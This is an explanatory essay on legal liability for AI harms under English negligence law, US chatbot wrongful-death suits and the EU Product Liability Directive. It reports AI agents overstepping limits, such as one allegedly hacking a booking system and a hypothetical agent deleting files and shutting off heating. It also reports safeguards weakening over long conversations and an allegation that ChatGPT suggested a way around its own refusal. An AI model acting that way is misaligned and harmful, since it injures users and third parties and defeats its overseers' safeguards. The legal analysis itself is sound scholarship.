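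The patient must also prove that proper care would have led to an earlier diagnosis. Experts may be able to help by running the same scan through the tool under different conditions, if someone has kept the right version. If the builder or the trust failed to keep records it should have, a court may treat the patient's evidence generously. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a shipping company had not measured the noise that allegedly damaged a seaman's hearing. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, similarly argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control.

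The final statement adds another approach for cases with several wrongdoers. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of waste plants, one of them run by AI, that pollute a river. If three plants each carelessly release four tonnes of waste, and fish die once the total passes seven, each plant's operator can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its share. All three operators can still be held liable, because each materially contributed to the damage. This approach could help a patient whom several firms had failed, but not one who cannot show that anyone's carelessness played a part.

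### Does generality protect a developer?

The firm that trained the underlying model is in a stronger position than the builder. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the taskforce's view that, in most circumstances, such a developer is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the harmful one.

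Taken literally, this rewards a developer for making its model as general as possible. A firm that sells one model for scans, contracts and poetry could argue that it never considered hospitals, while a firm whose model only reads scans can hardly deny that patients are at risk. The same pattern appears when criminals misuse a model. Pinsent Masons quote the taskforce as saying that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" for liability to arise.

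The statement compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people but is not liable when they do. It allows rare exceptions where a firm has created a "source of danger". A&O Shearman question the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage than a knife. They also point to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably break it up in dangerous conditions.

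One defence of the taskforce's position is that the builder chose the use and could test for it. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* argues that responsibility will depend on who controlled the relevant risk. The defence is sensible when the fault lies in how the builder adapted the model. It is less convincing when the fault was in the model from the start, since the builder usually cannot retrain the model or see how the developer tested it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the related point that no firm can see the whole supply chain.

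A claimant's best answer is that a developer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing a particular customer. A developer that advertises its model's scores on medical exams can expect hospitals to use it. A developer that knows its model invents facts can expect it to do so in any setting, whether a hospital or a law firm, and can expect some of those inventions to hurt people. This argument is compatible with the statement, under which a developer may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm.

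The developer can reply that it warned builders to test the model for their own purposes, and that English courts are reluctant to impose a duty towards an unlimited class of people. Both points are reasonable, but the warning is a much better defence if the developer also disclosed what it knew about the fault. If courts accept that a model is general-purpose as a complete defence, developers will have a reason not to find out how customers use their models.

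Legislation could reverse the incentive. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, would make developers of the most powerful general models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but would exclude narrow tools. Developers would then face greater liability for making a model general. But the bill would do little for a patient whose tumour was missed, because it is aimed at harm on a much larger scale.

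### When a firm's chatbot is wrong

A chatbot can also cause loss by giving a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada over the bereavement discount was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was wrong, that the airline made it carelessly, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal found for him on every point. It said that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another.

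*Moffatt* is a weak guide to harder cases. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody examined what careful testing would have involved. Sookman also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case was about an ordinary scripted program.

Under the English statement, too, a court would probably treat a chatbot's answers as the firm's own if the firm presented the chatbot as speaking for it. Slaughter and May explain that to decide whether the firm was negligent, the court should look at decisions about design, testing and deployment, not just at the wrong answer. A firm that had tested its chatbot well might therefore win a case like the one Air Canada lost. Winning would be harder if the answer had persuaded the customer to sign a contract with the firm, because the Misrepresentation Act 1967 then requires the firm to prove that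 it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said.

The taskforce suggests that a firm is less likely to be responsible if it labels the answers as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed them. German courts have been less receptive to such arguments. In May 2026 a court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic medicine company to stop its chatbot from falsely calling two doctors specialists. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a Munich court, in a case about Google's AI-written search summaries, was not persuaded by the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Neither ruling was final when these reports appeared. A general disclaimer also fits poorly with the purpose of a customer service chatbot, which the firm provides for customers to rely on.

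Users also have some responsibility, and the final statement confirms that a court can reduce damages when claimants were partly at fault. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement's example of a driver who follows an AI's route across soft, tidal sands despite knowing the danger, and then claims the cost of recovering the vehicle.

For defamation, the taskforce dropped the draft's distinction between primary and secondary publishers. It now asks whether a firm participated in or authorised the publication, which is more likely if someone reviewed the text first. Firms could conclude that it is safer not to review text, but a firm that deliberately uses AI to publish to the public may still be liable.

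### Contracts, and people who have none

Firms in the chain can agree in advance who will bear a loss. Suppose the hospital trust pays its patient £2 million. The builder has promised to cover such losses up to £500,000, and the model developer has promised the builder up to £50,000. If those caps apply to every claim between the firms, the trust bears £1.5 million, the builder £450,000 and the developer £50,000, even if the developer was mostly at fault. A&O Shearman calls firms like the builder the "squeezed middle", because they may have to accept liability to customers without being able to pass it on to a much larger supplier.

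The patient signed none of these contracts, and they do not reduce what the patient can claim, but they can affect whether there is money to pay the claim. A small builder that has accepted more liability than it can afford may go bankrupt. Clyde & Co also warn that many insurance policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI.

Outsiders who lose only money have a weaker claim because English courts, like California's, usually refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A customer who relied on a firm's chatbot may be able to show this, but a stranger whose business suffers because an AI agent shut down someone else's computers probably cannot.

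If everyone in the supply chain was careful, the injured person usually has nobody to claim from. Strict product liability is an exception, but in England it covers few AI systems beyond those inside physical products. Where it doesn't apply, the risk of harm "lies where it falls", according to the legal statement quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), so the patient with the missed tumour would bear the whole loss.

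## The American lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

In the United States, parents whose children died after long conversations with a chatbot are suing the company that made it. They argue that the chatbot was a defective product, a claim that could succeed without proof that anyone was careless. No court has yet tested this argument at a full trial. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed court records up to October 25 and found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. None seems to have followed by early December.

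### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk with invented characters whose lines come from a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app. Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

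That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* to go ahead. She took Garcia's allegations as true and asked only whether they could support a claim. She found a duty of care because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

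Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that the app's model had begun at Google, that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot on safety grounds, and that its employees had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway held that it could be inferred from these allegations that Google actually knew the app was defective.

The parties announced a settlement in principle on January 7, 2026, ahead of a trial due that November. Moen reports that other families settled with the same defendants. On October 12, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it arranges to pay its creditors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions the company's struggles with revenue as well as the lawsuits. Garcia permanently dropped the case on October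 15, and the settlement terms are not on the public record.

### Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after extensive interactions with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025). His parents, Matt and Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before his death.

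OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says that he had been at risk for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help, and that he broke the terms of use.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve California lawsuits over ChatGPT, apparently including the Raines'. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), he paused them until a trial judge took over. No trial date for *Raine* appears to be public, and there seems to be no ruling yet on whether OpenAI is liable.

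| Related suits | What the claimants allege | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Texas families against Character Technologies | The app harmed their children | Ended October 21 by joint request |
| Other coordinated ChatGPT cases in California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts | No known ruling on liability, and more cases arriving |
| Federal suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams | ChatGPT confirmed her son's belief that she was spying on him | Continuing |
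| Federal suit over the 2025 Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Nine suits by state attorneys general | OpenAI made false claims about safety | No known ruling on liability |

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing several of the families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight of the nine state suits date from the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, particularly parents. Unlike a family, a state does not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

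### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability developed for physical goods, and American courts have usually refused to extend it to words and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Chatbot companies also argue that they provide a service rather than a product, since the software runs on their own computers.

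Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in it, such as missing age checks and the lack of a way to report problems, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in what its characters said. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which Lyft's app counted as a product because the claim was that its design had distracted a driver.

This line is hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but the most serious allegations concern sentences that nobody at the company wrote, produced through a training process that the company did design. A family can call a chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing teenager a design fault, and the company can reply that the family is objecting to words. The family's argument is more persuasive when the tendency appears across many users, because the complaint then depends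 less on any one message.

Conway's ruling does not bind California judges. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims proceed. If the Raines lose on product liability, they can probably still go to trial for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### Is the output protected speech?

If a chatbot's output has full First Amendment protection, a court can hold the company liable for it only on much narrower grounds. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music.

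Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the Constitution protects, without explaining why the comparison held. She then turned to whether any human being has expressed anything when a company leaves a choice to an AI, a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

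The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that chatbot output is speech. It said that putting words together into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever the technology, and that developers make expressive choices in training. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. Conway refused permission for an early appeal and pointed to the claims about the app's design, according to BASIS Independent's *Week 2.5*, a student blog.

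The argument about expressive choices could weaken a developer's defense elsewhere in the same case, because the more the developer presents the output as its own expression, the harder it will be to claim that it could not have foreseen that output. A developer can avoid this problem by relying on the listener's rights, since a listener may have a right to hear something that nobody in particular chose to say.

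Even if the output is speech, some of it may be unprotected. Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot's reply is addressed to one person, who may have just told the chatbot that he is in danger. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide, and held that free speech did not protect her. Other claims, such as one over missing parental controls, barely involve speech.

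Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give claimants "false hope". He could be right, because the case settled before any court had heard evidence on the speech question.

### A safer design when behaviour is learned

California has two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. In many other states, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative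 design existed.

Although an engineer can sketch a safer loader, nobody can remove the part of a language model that produced a particular reply. A claimant therefore has to propose either better controls around the model or a model trained differently.

It is easier to argue that a company should have added controls. It can check ages, alert parents, limit very long sessions, or end a conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) detects a crisis. None of this requires anyone to understand how the model works. OpenAI's later changes suggest that some of these controls were feasible. Soon after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to introduce parental controls within a month and to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive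 conversations* (2026) describes later updates for risks that emerge gradually. These measures have drawbacks. An automatic cut-off might leave someone with nobody to talk to, and age checks can mean collecting more personal data. A jury could reasonably decide that a company should have alerted parents but was right not to end the conversation.

A different model is harder to offer as the alternative, because it will also fail sometimes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. Suppose that the new model fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The chance that it would have avoided a particular bad answer is then

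1 − (new failure rate ÷ old failure rate),

or between 39 and 52 per cent. A civil claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not, so these averages would leave a family close to the line. GPT-5 also came out four months after Adam died, and OpenAI could say that it was not a feasible alternative at the time.

Averages are a crude guide because months of conversation contain many answers. Experts could instead feed the user's real messages into another model and compare its replies with the originals. This works well for the first reply that differs. After that, the comparison becomes speculative, because the user might have responded differently to the other model's reply.

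### Warning of a weakness that the firm cannot remove

In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knows about or could know about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case. A manufacturer usually doesn't have to warn of dangers that everyone recognises.

A developer that cannot fix a problem should still warn people about it. Some useful medicines have serious side effects that nobody can eliminate, and American law generally lets companies sell them as long as they warn about the risks. The same reasoning suits language models quite well, because a developer that has seen its safeguards weaken in long conversations knows enough to warn people, even if it doesn't know why this happens. However, a warning is not a substitute for an inexpensive safeguard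 that would have prevented the harm.

A warning has to be specific enough to change what someone does. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives a parent little reason to worry about suicide, but a notice that its protections against self-harm may weaken over a long conversation might lead the parent to check how long their child's conversations are. A teenager in crisis is much less likely to act on either notice, so it matters whether the company reaches the parents.

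Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. The defence objected in one of its motions that she had not shown that she habitually read warnings or monitored his use of technology. Conway ruled that she did not have to show this when filing a claim, though a jury might well have asked about it at trial.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines' lawsuit became news, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI also said it had failed to block some content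 because its classifiers underestimated how serious it was.

For the Raines, this is good evidence that the weakness was real and not confined to Adam's conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem but did not say when. If staff knew before April 2025, the failure-to-warn claim is strong. If they found out only by reviewing what had happened to Adam, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI could have found out sooner. They could fairly argue that a company should test very long conversations if its product allows them.

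OpenAI can use the same statement to show that it had safeguards, that they usually worked, and that it was candid about their limits. It can also argue that people who used ChatGPT after August 2025 had a public warning. That argument seems weak, since few teenagers or parents read a company's blog. And in a suit over a later death, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about the safeguards' limits.

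California does not let a claimant use later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines might therefore be able to use the new parental controls to show a defect, but not negligence. An admission about an existing weakness is not a repair, so the rule probably does not exclude it.

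By October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 95 per cent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. If that figure is accurate, the weakness was easier to fix than the August statement might suggest. OpenAI can cite the improvement as evidence of diligence, but the Raines can ask why it did not do the work earlier.

### The terms of use and other causes

OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from seeking help to harm themselves or getting around safeguards. The defence has some legal basis, because California law divides fault by percentage even under strict liability.

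Misuse is much weaker as a complete defence, because it generally defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it clearly expected some users to ask for them. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around one of its refusals. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia tried to do on her son's behalf.

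The terms matter even less when the victim was not the user, because a person does not agree to them by being a user's victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers the federal suit, and the executor of Adams's estate has sued in California.

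The argument about other causes is more serious. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement because the first court filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It also reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Among that many people, some will die by suicide after using ChatGPT even if ChatGPT played no part. Despair can also lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use before a death does not show that the use caused the despair.

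The families do not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, because California's test is whether a defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm. If a user had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT, it is harder to argue that ChatGPT created the crisis, but not necessarily that it made the crisis worse, and OpenAI built its safeguards for such users. Both sides can use the transcripts, which contain the encouragement the Raines describe as well as the advice to seek help, but the transcripts can't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

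In the Florida State University case, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI has a better causation defence here than against the Raines because the shooting was someone else's deliberate crime. But OpenAI has said that it has a system that sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user planning to hurt others, so the judge or jury may want to know what that system detected in this case.

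### Behaviour that the firm had measured and accepted

Like the manufacturer of Matthias's lifts, a chatbot developer can know roughly how often its product fails but not be able to predict each failure. If reasonable testing did not reveal a dangerous kind of answer, a negligence claim will probably fail, although a claim for defective design might survive.

On April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and its other results looked good. OpenAI may not have foreseen how bad the update would be, but it would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

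By October 2025 OpenAI had measured how often its models' answers in conversations about suicide met the company's standard. The Decoder reports that the share rose from 77 to 91 per cent in an updated model. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in everyday use, but OpenAI knew about these failures and kept the product on sale.

That decision could still be reasonable, because going back to the older model would have meant more bad answers, and withdrawing ChatGPT would have deprived hundreds of millions of people of it. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI did about the failures that remained. Alerting parents would have been a small burden under the Hand formula.

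*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) is the best-known American case about a company that accepted a risk it had measured. Ford's crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. Managers knew of inexpensive fixes but sold the car without them. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Ford was at fault for leaving the tank unchanged after the tests, not for running them.

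If the Raines can prove their allegation that OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide, the company's position would be closer to Ford's. They would still need strong evidence that senior people knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it. It would then help OpenAI little to argue that individual replies are unpredictable, because people chose the rules. If the documents instead show that staff tested the safeguards, found a limit and worked on it, OpenAI will look more like the maker of a useful drug with a side effect it cannot eliminate. The case may then depend on whom OpenAI warned and when.

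## The EU Product Liability Directive and the case for liability without fault

In the United States, a family that sues over a chatbot may first have to persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, largely settles that question in the EU by counting software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, though a chatbot from 2025 would move to the new rules if an update changed it substantially.

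A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until December 9 to pass theirs. In early December it was unclear how many would be ready. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the Directive itself, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

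### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose a French company sells an AI agent that adjusts a home's heating, tidies computer files and pays bills. The company built the agent on a general-purpose model that an American developer runs in the cloud. In January 2028, soon after an update, the agent switches off the boiler in a translator's flat in Lyon to save energy while she is away. The pipes freeze and burst. She comes home, slips on the wet floor and breaks her wrist. The agent has also deleted her family photographs and some clients' files to free up storage, and sent €2,000 to the wrong account.

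The agent is a product even though the translator used it only over the internet. The French company is its manufacturer, and would be even if it had just put its brand on someone else's work. The American developer may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if its model was defective and made the agent defective. If both are liable, the translator can claim the full amount from either. Because the developer is outside the EU, she could also claim from whoever imported the model or from the developer's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one.

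In England, the developer might argue that its model had too many uses for it to foresee this one. That argument matters less under the Directive, where liability depends on whether the model was defective. The developer would have a stronger defence if it could prove that the defect lay in how the French company designed the agent. Neither company can limit what it pays her through its terms of use. National law can no longer cap the amount either, as German law did at €85 million.

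The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A company that makes software for its own use counts as a manufacturer only once it puts the software into service in the EU, so the directive probably would not cover an internal test in California. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a further law to cover testing and development.

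Chatbots raise another difficulty because, according to the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this case if its chatbot gave the same advice. The injured person could answer that the defect is in the software, which tends to produce dangerous advice, and that a newspaper has nothing comparable. The second argument seems better, but no court has yet had to choose between them.

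### Which losses count

The Directive protects people, not companies, and it covers only some of their losses. With invented figures, the translator's claim looks like this:

| Loss | Amount | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for her wrist, and earnings lost while it healed | €9,000 | Yes |
| Ruined floor and furniture | €12,000 | Yes |
| Recovering the family photographs | €1,500 | Yes, because she had no free backup |
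| Clients' files | €6,000 | No, because she used them for work |
| A printer she used only for work | €3,000 | No |
| Money sent to the wrong account | €2,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |

She can recover €22,500 of her €33,500 in losses. The directive would cover a laptop she used for both work and home, but not a file she used for both. Psychological harm counts if doctors recognise it. Discrimination and invasions of privacy do not count by themselves. She may be able to claim for them, and for her other losses, under different laws.

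These limits exclude much of the damage that AI agents have done so far. Neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face could use the Directive, because both are companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they will bear any losses themselves if they give an AI agent their login details. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In Europe, that person would have no claim under these rules.

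### Learning and updates after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The translator's injury alone does not prove a defect, but few people would expect a heating system to turn itself off in a hard frost. A line in the manual about possible errors would not free the French company from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

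Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive but, unlike its articles, do not bind courts. Even so, this recital would make it hard for a manufacturer to argue, as Matthias does, that nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

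Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The French company could not use this defence for its January update, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it remains liable for defects caused by its software, including machine learning, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. It may have an excuse if the owner failed to install an update, but this does not help cloud companies, which install updates themselves.

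The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. A developer that keeps substantially modifying its model may therefore face claims for much longer than a company whose product stays the same after sale.

### How opacity can count against the manufacturer

The translator still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She probably knows that the boiler went off and little else. If her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to hand over evidence such as logs and test results. It can also make them compile new documents and present the material in a form she can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. If a defendant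 fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. A missing log can be enough if the law required one. Once the translator has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

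Suppose the logs show only that the model sent the command, and the developer's engineers cannot explain why. In a negligence claim, the lack of an explanation would weaken the translator's case. Under Article 10(4) of the Directive, if technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she has to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them she would not have to explain how the AI works or how its workings make her case harder to prove.

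The companies can rebut the presumption, but a developer that does not know why its model turned off the boiler will struggle to show that the cause was not a defect. It might run the same situation through the model thousands of times and show that the model behaved sensibly unless the owner's own thermometer gave a false reading.

Article 10(4) will help claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so requiring only that it be likely would be a large change. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, which leaves little room for a lower standard. The article may also do less for families like the Raines, partly because they have to show what a despairing teenager would have done without the chatbot, which inspecting the model would not reveal.

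### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defective product by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. According to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew.

A developer does not meet this standard by showing that it could not understand its own model. A defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it, and developers often find faults by testing their models without knowing what causes them. The French company could have tested its agent in a simulated frost. Because the standard is objective, the company also gains little by choosing not to look for defects.

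A developer has a better argument if it knew that its models sometimes fail in a certain way but could not tell when. Judges have disagreed about a similar problem with blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence in the case of a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion, because no test could have detected the virus so soon after the donor's infection.

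Under the English approach, a developer that knows its agents sometimes take harmful shortcuts could not use the defence merely because it cannot predict the next shortcut. The defence would be more likely to succeed under the Dutch approach. The English reasoning fits the new Directive better, because the Dutch approach could often let manufacturers escape liability for the unexpected behaviour that the recitals say they should be liable for.

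The defence is strongest for behaviour that nobody had seen before. In April 2026 a developer could have argued that no one knew how to test for agents that organise themselves through a shared software store. That argument became much harder to make after OpenAI published its account in August. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that knowledge defeats the defence only if it was accessible, so the defence might survive if a rival laboratory had discovered the fault and kept it secret.

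The timing is also open to dispute. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, so a developer could argue that the first date is enough. The recitals mention only the period of control. If courts follow the recitals, a developer that keeps running a model could lose the defence once researchers learn how to find the fault.

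Member states can exclude the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. They can keep those exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. A new exclusion has to be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of product, which might include AI agents that control physical equipment. The translator's case is in France, where the existing exclusion would not help her, so the companies could try the defence.

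### Strict liability without a defect

Some people want to go further and make developers pay for harm their AI causes even if the AI was not defective. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) links the idea's growing support in October to a series of incidents with rogue agents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

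The best argument for strict liability is that the court does not need P, the missing probability in the Hand formula. The developer still needs it to decide which precautions are worth taking, but it can usually estimate the risk better than a jury can. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, strict liability could also remove a company's reason to avoid recording risks, since claimants would not need those records to prove carelessness.

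American law already imposes liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Porcaro admits that the rule has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, not stolen data. Courts also consider how common the activity is, how much good it does and how far reasonable care can reduce the danger. The comparison is stronger because few companies train frontier models, but weaker because OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion suggest that reasonable care can greatly reduce the danger. Courts also seldom apply the rule to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object, so the rule suits an internal hacking test better than a chatbot that a customer is using.

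Others compare AI to an animal. The keeper of a tiger pays if it escapes and bites someone, whatever precautions the keeper took. In Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises an insurer, supports the same rule for AI. But most models seem more like dogs. Under the traditional common law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. This rule would still cover OpenAI's decision to restart ExploitGym after July 5, but not a developer whose model had given no sign of trouble.

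In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), a Georgia court rejected a lawyer's similar argument that cars should be classed with ferocious animals, saying that the danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them". That reasoning was sensible for cars, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that acts for days without anyone directing it.

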